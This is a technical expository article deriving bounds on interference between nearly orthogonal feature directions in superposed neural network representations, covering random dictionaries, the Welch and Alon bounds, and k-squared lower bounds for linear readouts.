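# High-probability bounds on interference between nearly orthogonal feature directions

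## Features as directions, and the interference between them

Interference between features is an error in reading information out of a neural network. It arises when a layer represents more properties of its input than it has numbers to represent them with. The properties then share those numbers, so reading one property also returns a little of the others.

A network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers, its activations, and it is convenient to treat the list as a single vector h in d-dimensional space. The number d is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents: Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give as examples whether a text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive and whether it is about dogs. According to the linear representation hypothesis,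 each feature i has its own direction in activation space, a vector a_i of length 1, and the activations are the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value x_i of its feature:

h = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + … + x_m a_m

If the m directions are the columns of a d × m matrix A, called the dictionary, the same equation reads h = Ax. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, provide familiar evidence that features are directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) caution in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features are almost certainly complicated nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear.

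Any given text has few of the properties a text could have, so nearly all the x_i are zero. A feature is active when its value is nonzero, and the support is the set of active features. If at most k features can be active at once, the list of values is k-sparse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the hypothesis in this form, as a dictionary times a sparse vector, and also requires that feature values are never negative.

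A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the representation of more features than that, m greater than d, and it forces some of the directions to overlap. Language models seem to need it, since their layers have widths in the thousands and the number of things a text can be about is far larger. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, report training feature-finding models with tens of millions of features, and worry that they will eventually need billions. (The researcher chooses that number, so it is not a count of what the network contains.)

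Much of the evidence for superposition came from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and not everyone accepts it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known case, the image network InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But neurons can respond to several features even when the feature directions don't overlap. If two feature directions each line up with one neuron, rotating both by 45° in the plane they span makes each neuron respond to both features, yet the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Showing that neurons are clean therefore removes one old argument for superposition but doesn't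 settle how many feature directions there are. In a transformer, a layer's neurons usually outnumber the coordinates of the vector they add their output to, so even if each neuron had its own clean feature, some feature directions would overlap.

### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the benefit and the drawback of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through this case, which is also one of the arrangements that small networks learn in training. The feature directions are three unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, so the inner product of any two is cos 120° = −1/2. To read a feature, we take the inner product of the activations with its direction.

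Suppose only the first feature is active, with value t > 0. Then h = t a_1, and the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The last two should be zero. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns the readings into t, 0 and 0, so all three features are recovered exactly from two dimensions. Negative overlaps therefore cause no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Subtracting a small amount before the ReLU can also remove the errors from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true values.

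When two features are active at the same value t, recovery is no longer exact. If they are features 1 and 2, then since a_1 + a_2 = −a_3, the readings are t/2, t/2 and −t, and after the ReLU the right two features appear at half their strength. When all three are active at t, the vectors cancel and h = 0. The layer also produces h = 0 when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

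The harm from this interference depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs and two or more on about 0.03%. The arrangement therefore fails on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs where at least one feature is active. If each is active on 20% of inputs, the arrangement fails on more than one in five such inputs.

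### The readout equation

The same arithmetic works in any number of dimensions. Choose for feature i a readout, a vector b_i whose inner product with the activations serves as the estimate of x_i. Inserting the sum for h gives

estimate of x_i = ⟨b_i, h⟩ = Σ_j x_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩

Write g_ij for the overlap ⟨b_i, a_j⟩. In the simplest case the readout is tied, which means that b_i is the feature direction a_i itself. Then g_ii = 1, because a_i has length 1. Inactive features drop out of the sum, because their values are zero. What remains is

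estimate of x_i = x_i + Σ g_ij x_j, summed over the other active features j

The second part is the interference, or crosstalk. Its positive terms raise the estimate and its negative terms lower it. The equation also covers an inactive feature, whose x_i is zero, so its whole estimate is interference, made of up to k terms instead of up to k − 1. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, treats the two cases separately because interference can make an inactive feature look present or hide an active one. Scaling h does not help, since it multiplies signal and interference alike. Real activations may also contain a remainder that no feature accounts for, which adds a third term to the estimate, a source of noise separate from interference.

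The Gram matrix G = AᵀA is the m × m table of inner products between feature directions. Its diagonal entries are 1 and, for tied readouts, its off-diagonal entries are the overlaps g_ij. For the three directions at 120°, every off-diagonal entry is −1/2. Without interference, G would be the identity, which has rank m. But G has rank at most d, because A has only d rows, so some interference is unavoidable when m exceeds d. Olah and colleagues also interpret G as the effective weights between features in a small network that copies its input through a narrow layer. Interference then appears as spurious connections between features, as well as errors in reading them.

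Two numbers summarise the table. The coherence μ is the largest absolute overlap between two different features. The mean-square coherence is the average squared overlap of one feature with all the others. In the triangle, all the overlaps are equal, so μ is 1/2 and the mean-square coherence is μ², or 1/4. In a large dictionary, a single pair of near-duplicate features pushes μ close to 1 but hardly changes the mean-square coherence.

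Readouts need not be tied. Garg and colleagues draw overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions, then choose each feature's readout to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction, which recovers both features without interference. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction. These overlaps are entries in the table BᵀA, where the columns of B are the readouts. This table too has rank at most d, so when m exceeds d, no choice of readouts can recover all m features without interference.

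### The worst case, and a sum of random signs

How large can the interference get? Suppose that feature values lie between −1 and 1. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, each term is at most μ in size, and there are at most k terms. So

|interference| ≤ Σ |g_ij| |x_j| ≤ kμ

This bound is useful because it needs only one number from the dictionary, μ, and holds for every input with at most k active features. The error stays below ε if μ is smaller than ε/k. The bound can be exact. In the triangle with two features active at value 1, k is 2 and μ is 1/2, so the bound kμ is 1. The inactive third feature receives two interference terms of −1/2, so its readout is −1 instead of 0.

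In a wide layer with many active features, the same bound is usually too loose to be useful. With a coherence of 0.02 and 100 active features, kμ = 2. This is twice the largest value a feature can have, so the bound does not rule out an absent feature reading as strongly present. Interference reaches this level only if every overlap involved is as large as the largest in the whole dictionary, which for 100,000 features means the largest among five billion pairs. All the products g_ij x_j must also have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If the signs were independent coin flips, the probability that all 100 agree would be less than one in 10²⁹.

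Suppose the interference is a sum of k terms s_j c_j, where c_j is the size of a term and each sign s_j is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of the sum is zero. Its square is Σ c_j² plus cross terms of the form s_i s_j c_i c_j, which average to zero because s_i s_j is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The root-mean-square size of the interference is therefore the square root of Σ c_j². Since no c_j exceeds μ, this is at most μ√k. For the 100 features, this bound is 0.2, compared with the worst-case 2. The interference is typically smaller still if most overlaps are well below μ, because its root-mean-square size depends on the average squared overlap rather than the largest overlap.

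| Active features k | Worst case kμ, with μ = 0.02 | Random signs μ√k, with μ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1 |

The worst-case figure reaches 1, the size of the largest possible signal, when k = 1/μ, which is 50 here, while the random-sign figure reaches 1 only when k = 1/μ², which is 2,500 here.

A similar gap between worst-case and typical bounds has long been known in compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. *Two are better than one* (2011) recounts that Donoho and coauthors first used coherence to obtain guarantees for all sparse signals, and that Tropp, and Candès with Plan, later proved tighter bounds for most supports, assuming that the nonzero values are independent with a median of zero, so that neither sign is favoured. For well-balanced dictionaries, *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel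 Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) gives a condition of the form k ≤ C/μ², with C a constant. When μ is about 1/√d, this allows a number of active features proportional to d, whereas worst-case arguments from coherence allow only about √d. The scaling carries over to the readout equation, but the constants do not, because these theorems concern recovery by optimisation, a more powerful decoder than a single inner product.

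However, μ√k is a typical size, not a ceiling, because some combinations of signs still produce the full kμ. A √k bound can therefore hold with high probability at best. Making it hold for all m features at once requires some extra margin, because there are more chances for it to fail. Vompa gives the resulting width as order k log m, compared with order k² log m for a bound that covers every sparse input.

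### Why the difference matters for proofs

A proof that a network behaves well has to bound interference, usually in many places. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write short proofs of accuracy guarantees for small transformers. They found that if errors have no visible structure and the proof assumes the worst case for each, the errors soon add up and make the guarantee vacuous. Gross gave an example with features in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. When 100 features are active and the proof treats each one separately, the feature of interest comes with 99 error terms, all at full size.

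Replacing k with √k would make many such sums acceptably small, if the replacement were justified. A probabilistic justification must specify what is random, because a trained network's weights are fixed and it runs deterministically. Vompa draws the feature directions at random, so the result holds for almost all dictionaries but does not establish whether a particular dictionary is among them. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and let the inputs vary. If feature values are never negative, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they cannot supply the random signs, and any cancellation has to come from the overlaps and from which features are active together.

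Independent signs are enough for the coin-flip calculation, but they are a strong assumption about those overlaps and combinations, and a useful theorem should need a weaker one. There is also an obvious reason to doubt that trained networks meet such assumptions. "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur in the same texts, and a network may give them similar directions so that each helps in reading the other. Their overlap is then positive and they are active together, so their contributions to each other's readings add up, whereas the √k argument needs them to cancel.

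## How small the overlap between two random directions is

Interference is a sum of overlaps, each multiplied by a feature value, so bounding it starts with the size of a single overlap. The simplest model draws each feature direction independently and uniformly at random. Training doesn't produce directions this way, but the model is easy to calculate with and gives a baseline for judging measured overlaps.

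### One pair

The overlap between two random unit vectors a and b in d dimensions is their inner product ⟨a, b⟩. Since all orientations are equally likely, we can rotate the space until b lies along the first axis without changing the distribution of a. The overlap is then the first coordinate of a. Its distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of a's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has variance 1/d, and its typical size is 1/√d.

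A comparison of volumes shows how rare much larger overlaps are. The unit vectors whose overlap with b is at least μ form a cap on the sphere, centred on b. Straight lines from the centre of the sphere to the points of the cap fill a cone, and the cone's share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's surface. When μ is at most 1/√2, the whole cone fits inside a smaller ball with radius √(1 − μ²) and its centre at μb. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so

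P(⟨a, b⟩ ≥ μ) ≤ (1 − μ²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dμ²/2)

where the last step uses 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). The opposite cap, where the overlap is at most −μ, has the same size. Adding the two gives the pairwise tail bound:

P(|⟨a, b⟩| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

The bound also holds for larger μ, by a slightly different argument. The bound is an example of concentration of measure. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator perpendicular to any given direction.

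For a layer of width 4,096, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. An overlap of 0.1 or more has a probability below three in a billion.

### Every pair at once

A dictionary of a million features has about half a trillion pairs, so even very rare overlaps will occur somewhere in it. Garg and colleagues bound the largest one for a slightly different random dictionary, in which every coordinate of every direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, each with probability one half. All these vectors have length exactly 1, and the overlap of two of them is

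⟨a_i, a_j⟩ = (X_1 + X_2 + … + X_d)/d

where each X is the product of two independent random signs, and so is a random sign itself. The d signs are independent of one another.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds such a sum. For a random sign X and any λ > 0, the average of exp(λX) is (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2, which is at most exp(λ²/2), as comparing their power series term by term shows. Because the signs are independent, the average of exp(λ(X_1 + … + X_d)) is the product of the individual averages, so it is at most exp(dλ²/2). A positive quantity reaches L with probability at most its average divided by L. Taking L = exp(λdμ) shows that the sum reaches dμ with probability at most exp(dλ²/2 − λdμ). Choosing λ = μ minimizes this bound, giving exp(−dμ²/2), and doubling it to include large negative sums gives the same tail bound as before.

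By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs has an overlap above μ is at most

m(m − 1)/2 × 2 exp(−dμ²/2) ≤ m² exp(−dμ²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for d or for μ gives

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))  or  μ = √((4 ln m + 2 ln(1/δ))/d)

The union bound doesn't require the overlaps to be independent. In a dictionary with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, they can't all be independent, because the half-trillion overlaps depend on only about four billion coordinates.

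For this dictionary and δ = 0.01, the formula gives μ ≈ 0.125. With probability at least 99%, no two of the million directions overlap by more than about 0.125, which is eight times the typical overlap. The bound depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, and on the width through a square root. The table shows both effects for three of the widths that Luisto (2025) lists in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*.

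| Width d | Typical overlap | Bound on the largest overlap, 1 million features | Bound on the largest overlap, 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.036 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.087 |

*Bounds that hold with probability at least 99% for random directions.*

The bound is fairly tight. If we approximate each overlap by a normal variable with variance 1/d, the largest overlap among a million directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.11. A given feature's largest overlap with any other is usually about 0.08. Fewer than a hundred of the half-trillion pairs exceed 0.1, so a random dictionary's coherence depends on a few exceptional pairs.

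The probability δ is over the random draw of the dictionary, and the coherence of any particular dictionary can be computed directly. The random argument still proves that dictionaries with low coherence exist, because if the probability of failure is below 1, at least one dictionary satisfies the coherence bound.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Explanations of superposition often derive near-orthogonality from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma instead. The lemma applies to any n points in a space of any dimension. For any ε between 0 and 1, if d > 8 ln n/ε², there is a linear map into d dimensions that multiplies the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The constant 8 varies between proofs, and Luisto lists values as high as 200.

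To obtain feature directions, apply the lemma to the m standard basis vectors of an m-dimensional space, together with the origin. The images of the basis vectors are the columns of L, so L is already a dictionary apart from the lengths of its columns. Let u and v be two of these columns. Their squared lengths are their squared distances from the image of the origin, so they lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The original basis vectors are at squared distance 2 from each other, so the squared distance between u and v lies between 2(1 − ε) and 2(1 + ε). Inserting these limits into

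2⟨u, v⟩ = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²

shows that ⟨u, v⟩ lies between −2ε and 2ε. To rescale u and v to length 1, divide by the product of their lengths, which is at least 1 − ε. The overlap is then at most 2ε/(1 − ε) in absolute value.

This route gives much weaker bounds than the direct argument. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest ε allowed is about 0.164, which permits overlaps as large as 0.39. The direct argument proves that a dictionary exists with overlaps of at most 0.116. In 768 dimensions, Luisto calculates that the lemma with ε = 1/6, which permits overlaps up to 0.4, guarantees only 13 directions, although 768 perpendicular ones exist. With the same limit of 0.4, the union bound guarantees more than 20 trillion. The lemma is weaker here because it applies to arbitrary sets of points, whereas near-orthogonality only needs it for one very symmetrical set.

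More importantly for interference, the lemma controls only distances between the listed points, here pairs of directions, and not sums of many directions. Suppose 100 feature directions share a small common component, giving each pair an overlap of exactly +0.125. Every pair passes the test. But if all 100 features are active with value 1, the tied readout of any of them returns 1 + 99 × 0.125, or about 13.4, instead of 1. Independent random directions are very unlikely to line up this way, but proving it requires a bound on the whole sum. One could add sums of directions to the list of points, but there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features from a million, and the required width grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

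### The least overlap possible

The Welch bound prevents even a carefully designed dictionary from having a much smaller average squared overlap than a random one.

The proof uses only the rank and trace of the Gram matrix G. Its rank is at most d, so it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. They add up to the trace, which is m, because all m diagonal entries are 1. For a fixed sum, the sum of squares is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least d(m/d)² = m²/d. That sum of squares also equals the sum of all the squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes m of it, so

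Σ g_ij² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d, summed over all i ≠ j

There are m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries. Dividing by this number gives the Welch bound:

average squared overlap ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1))

The size of the largest overlap is at least the square root of the lower bound on the average squared overlap. For three directions in a plane, that bound is 1/4, so at least one overlap must have size 1/2 or more. Three directions spaced 120° apart attain this minimum.

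When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/d, the average squared overlap of random directions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that average exceeds the bound by about 0.4%.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the Welch bound holds for any readouts that each return their own feature at full strength. Without that condition, shrinking the readouts would shrink the overlaps, but it would shrink the signal too. They also measured seven random dictionaries, using the best linear readouts for each, and found average squared overlaps at most 0.05% above the bound. For 40 learned dictionaries, the excess was between 0.5% and 20%. A dictionary's closeness to the bound is therefore no evidence that training has arranged its features cleverly.

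The Welch bound allows the largest overlap to be much smaller than the random dictionary's guarantee. In the running example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound only requires some pair to overlap by at least 0.0156, while the guarantee is an upper limit of 0.125.

### Structured dictionaries with a smaller largest overlap

Some dictionaries reach the lower figure. Two orthonormal bases are mutually unbiased if every vector of one has an overlap of ±1/√d with every vector of the other. In four dimensions, three bases are mutually unbiased: the standard basis; the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2; and the four vectors with one entry of −1/2 and three of +1/2. Together they give 12 directions with no overlap larger than 1/2.

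According to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), a space of d dimensions has at most d/2 + 1 such bases, and error-correcting codes called Kerdock codes produce that many in certain dimensions. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) credits the original construction to Cameron and Seidel. The construction works for d = 4,096, a power of 4, and gives 2,049 bases containing about 8.4 million directions, any two of which have an overlap of 0 or ±1/64. Any million of these directions have a coherence of 0.0156, which is an eighth of the bound guaranteed for random directions and almost exactly the Welch limit. With feature values of at most 1, the worst-case bound kμ reaches 1 at 64 active features, compared with 8 for the random dictionary.

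This advantage doesn't carry over to typical interference. Almost every overlap in a set of complete bases has size 1/64, while the overlaps in a random dictionary vary around that size, so the average squared overlap is almost the same in both. If the signs of the terms are random, the root-mean-square interference is therefore about the same too.

Counting caps on the sphere shows that m directions can be arranged with a largest overlap of about √(2 ln m/d), or 0.082 in the running example. Each direction excludes a cap containing all vectors that overlap it by more than μ, and as long as the caps don't cover the sphere, there is room for another direction. The value above is the μ at which the caps' total area equals the sphere's, and it is roughly a random feature's largest overlap with any other. This doesn't prove that random placement is close to the best possible, because the caps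 may overlap each other as long as no direction lies inside another's cap. The 8.4 million directions above have a largest overlap less than a fifth of the value this calculation gives for them.

Caps with half the angular radius cannot overlap, so counting them gives a valid upper limit on the number of directions, but the limit is far too high to be useful. Luisto calculates a limit of about 10¹³⁴ directions in 768 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.1, while simulations reach between 10³ and 10⁵. For exactly perpendicular directions, the same method gives a limit of about 10¹¹⁶, although the true maximum is 768.

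Random placement works especially poorly when the allowed overlap is only a few times 1/√d. In 768 dimensions, an overlap of 0.1 is less than three times the typical overlap, and the union bound guarantees only six directions.

### How the limit grows with the number of features

The limit on overlaps changes abruptly at 1/√d. For μ below this value, a rearrangement of the Welch bound, given in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025), shows that the number of directions is at most

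m ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²)

With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.01, this allows at most 6,936 directions. Raising μ to 0.0156 allows the 8.4 million.

Above 1/√d, the Welch bound no longer limits the number of directions. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, gives a limit that does. Suppose a matrix has m rows and columns, ones on its diagonal and all other entries at most μ in absolute value, with μ between 1/√m and 1/2. Then its rank d satisfies

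d ≥ c ln m/(μ² ln(1/μ))

for some positive constant c. Random directions need a width of order ln m/μ², so no arrangement can improve on that rate by more than a factor of order ln(1/μ). Alon uses the result to show that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is nearly optimal too, and Garg and colleagues use it to limit linear readout.

The proof strengthens the Welch argument by raising every entry of the Gram matrix to a power p. The diagonal entries stay at 1, while the off-diagonal ones shrink to at most μ^p. The rank grows, but only to a limited extent, because ⟨a_i, a_j⟩^p is itself an inner product between longer vectors, built from all products of p coordinates of a_i and of a_j. There are D = (d + p − 1 choose p) different products of this kind, so the new matrix has rank at most D. Applying the Welch argument to it gives

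D ≥ m/(1 + (m − 1)μ^(2p))

If we choose p so that μ^p is about 1/√m, then p is about ln m/(2 ln(1/μ)) and the right-hand side is about m/2. Since D is at most (e(d + p)/p)^p, the inequality holds only if d is at least of order p/μ², which is Alon's bound.

The inequality also gives explicit numbers. For 4,096 dimensions, the best choices of p in the three rows of the table below are 1, 2 and 3.

| Number of directions | Least possible value of the largest overlap, from this argument | Guarantee for random directions, δ = 0.01 |
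|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.0156 | 0.125 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0185 | 0.150 |
| 10¹² | 0.021 | 0.171 |

Both columns grow slowly, but they stay a factor of about eight apart. A bound can therefore be optimal up to a logarithmic factor and still leave a large gap at the sizes of real layers. Mutually unbiased bases show that the factor ln(1/μ) is sometimes needed. With m ≈ d²/2 directions and μ = 1/√d, (ln m)/μ² is roughly 2d ln d, but only d dimensions are necessary. Alon left open whether the factor can be dropped when m is large enough compared with 1/μ.

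Mathematicians have also studied the problem through spherical codes, which are sets of unit vectors whose inner products are at most some threshold s. This definition allows large negative inner products, so it is less strict than requiring overlaps of at most s in absolute value. Any set of directions with overlaps of at most μ in absolute value is therefore a spherical code with s = μ, and upper limits on the size of such codes apply to it. The best general limits for fixed s dated from 1978 work by Kabatianskii and Levenshtein until an internal OpenAI model improved them in 2026 by an exponential factor for every fixed s between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presents the results. For s = 1/2, the new limit on the number of vectors grows as 2^(0.3966d), compared with 2^(0.4009d) for the old one.

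The theorem covers a fixed overlap such as 0.125, but only in the limit where s stays fixed and the dimension tends to infinity. Its error term has unspecified size, so it gives no definite bound at d = 4,096. Even if we ignore the corresponding term in the 1978 bound, that bound would allow about 10⁴⁶ directions with overlaps of at most 0.125. If the number of features grows only as a power of the width, the overlaps of a random dictionary shrink towards zero as √(ln m/d), so no fixed threshold describes them. The new result therefore doesn't narrow the gap in the table.

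## Bounds that hold for every sparse input

A uniform guarantee bounds the readout error on every input with at most k active features. If the columns of B are the readouts, the list of all m estimates is BᵀAx, and the guarantee is

|(BᵀAx)_i − x_i| < ε for every feature i and every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1

The same A and B must work for all of these inputs. With a million features, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 active ones, and a single choice with too much interference breaks the guarantee. Garg and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the smallest layer width at which some A and B satisfy the guarantee, and both bounds grow roughly as k².

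### A width that is enough

The upper bound uses tied readouts. Since interference is at most kμ, a coherence below ε/k keeps every error below ε. This test, the coherence certificate, works for any dictionary whose overlaps we can compute, wherever the dictionary came from. To find a width at which random directions pass it with probability at least 1 − δ, set μ = ε/k in the earlier formula for random directions:

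d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

For fixed δ, the required width is of order k² log m/ε². The number of features m can still grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed, but doubling k quadruples the required width.

If features are either absent (0) or present (1), an error limit of 1/2 is natural because a threshold at 1/2 then separates the two cases. For a million features with 20 active and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a width of about 103,000, or 25 times the 4,096 of the running example. For 100 active features it gives 2.6 million, which is more than the number of features, so every feature could have its own perpendicular direction.

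Designed directions can do much better. Mutually unbiased bases, with their coherence of 1/√d, pass the test once d exceeds k²/ε², with no logarithmic factor, provided they supply enough directions. In 4,096 dimensions they do, and kμ is only about 0.31 for 20 active features. More generally, *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (2012) gives a deterministic construction with coherence ε/k and a width of order

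(k²/ε²) × min{log m, (log m/log(k/ε))²}

The second expression in the braces is smaller than the first when log(k/ε) exceeds √(log m), so random directions are wasteful when many features are active.

The coherence certificate can't do much better than this. When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 1/√d, so kμ < ε requires a width of order k²/ε². Shi and colleagues point out that this limits the certificate but doesn't rule out better linear readouts. Untied readouts can succeed where the test fails, as with "cat" and "happy", so a lower bound on the width has to cover every choice of A and B.

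### Why linear readouts need a width of almost k²

Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). They assume a smaller width and construct an input that breaks the guarantee.

The guarantee constrains the overlaps g_ij in the table BᵀA. If only feature i is active, with value 1, its estimate must be within ε of 1, so g_ii is at least 1 − ε. If feature i is inactive and k other features are active with value 1, the estimate of feature i is the sum of k overlaps, which must be smaller than ε in absolute value.

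An overlap between different features is large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. If k large overlaps in a readout's row have the same sign, their sum exceeds ε in absolute value. It is therefore enough to find a readout with 2k large overlaps, since at least k of them must share a sign.

**Every big group of features contains a large overlap.** The table has rank at most d, and Alon's bound requires a high rank of any matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. Applying the bound once to the whole table would produce only one large overlap. Garg and colleagues apply it instead to every principal submatrix of size r = m/(4k + 1), which means choosing any r features and keeping only their rows and columns. The rank of the submatrix is still at most d. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry leaves the rank unchanged and makes the diagonal 1. If the submatrix had no large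 overlap, its off-diagonal entries would now be at most ε/((1 − ε)k), and Alon's bound would give

d ≥ c · ((1 − ε)²k²/ε²) · ln r/ln((1 − ε)k/ε)

for some positive constant c. If d is smaller than this, any r features must include a pair with a large overlap. The table need not be symmetric, because averaging it with its transpose at most doubles the rank, which only changes c.

**Some readout has 2k large overlaps.** The proof uses a graph with one point for each feature, where two points are joined if either feature's readout has a large overlap with the other's direction. Any r points then include a joined pair, so Turán's theorem implies that the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. The graph with the fewest lines divides the points into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and joins every pair within a group, so any r points include two from the same group. Each line represents at least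 one large overlap, and the table has m rows, so some row contains at least m/(2r) − 1/2 large overlaps. This equals 2k when r = m/(4k + 1).

That row contains k large overlaps of the same sign. When the corresponding features are active with value 1, these overlaps add up, so the readout returns a value larger than ε in size when it should return 0. This contradicts the guarantee, so d must satisfy the inequality above, whose bound is of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) for fixed ε.

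The theorem leaves c unspecified, but the same steps give a number for the running example. With a million features, k = 20 and ε = 1/2, an overlap is large if it exceeds 0.025, and r is 12,345. The Welch bound, used in place of Alon's, implies that any 12,345 features in fewer than 1,417 dimensions include a large overlap, whether or not the readouts are tied, provided that each readout returns its own feature at full strength. Such readouts therefore need at least 1,417 dimensions, and 4,096 are enough if the features come from mutually unbiased bases, far fewer than the 103,000 from the random construction.

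Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, sketches the same combination of a rank bound with Turán's theorem. He also proves, by another method, that large overlaps cannot be confined to a few pairs when the width d is close to the minimum. If every entry of the table is within 1/3 of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, and d is at most a constant times log m, then a fixed fraction of all entries have size at least of order 1/√d.

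### Conditions of the lower bound

Garg and colleagues require ε > √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, or equivalently m > 5k³/ε². This keeps ε/k above 1/√r, the range in which Alon's bound applies. With ε = 1/2, m must be more than 160,000 features for k = 20 and more than 20 million for k = 100. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mainly interested in k of order log m. Shi and colleagues state the result only for k of that order, with a fixed ε below 1/2 and sufficiently large m.

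The proof uses only inputs whose feature values are 0 or 1, so the theorem still holds when feature values must be nonnegative. The proof also restricts only the overlaps between readouts and feature directions, not those between different feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct valid examples in which the feature directions are far from perpendicular. But the proof requires every combination of k features to be a possible input, so the theorem doesn't apply if the k features that interfere most with a readout never occur together.

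After taking an inner product, a neuron adds a bias and applies an activation function. In the triangle, a ReLU removed all the interference as long as only one feature was active, but Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and activation function doesn't improve the rate. Suppose that features are 0 or 1 and that each neuron's output only has to be positive exactly when its feature is active. For an increasing activation function, this means that the inner product with the activations exceeds some threshold t_i exactly when feature i is active. The errors in the inner product can then be large, as long as they never push it across the threshold.

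We can rescale each readout so that g_ii = 1. The threshold is then below 1, because the readout must detect feature i when it is active alone, and at least 0, because it must not detect feature i when nothing is active. If the width is below the bound, the earlier argument gives a readout with many overlaps that share a sign and exceed 1/(k − 1) in magnitude. If they are positive, activating k of these features without feature i gives a sum above 1, which is a false positive. If they are negative, activating feature i with k − 1 of them gives a sum below 0, which is a false negative. Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case. Their theorem, stated for k < √m, gives a bound of the same order, (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

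### Decoders that solve for all active features together

The k² rate applies only to decoders that read each feature separately. Compressed sensing uses decoders that solve for all the feature values at once. Candès and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a linear program can recover sparse signals from a small number of random measurements. The program finds the x′ with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies Ax′ = h, a method known as ℓ1 minimisation. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse x exactly with this method.

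The explanation is that A nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. The restricted isometry constant ρ_k is the smallest number for which

(1 − ρ_k)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + ρ_k)‖x‖²

holds for every k-sparse x. This definition comes from compressed sensing, where *Decoding by Linear Programming* argues that Gaussian random matrices have good constants for fairly large k. If ρ_2k is below 1, no two k-sparse inputs can produce the same activations, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero values and A can't shrink it to zero. Vompa cites a stronger condition, ρ_2k < √2 − 1, which guarantees that ℓ1 minimisation succeeds and tolerates noise.

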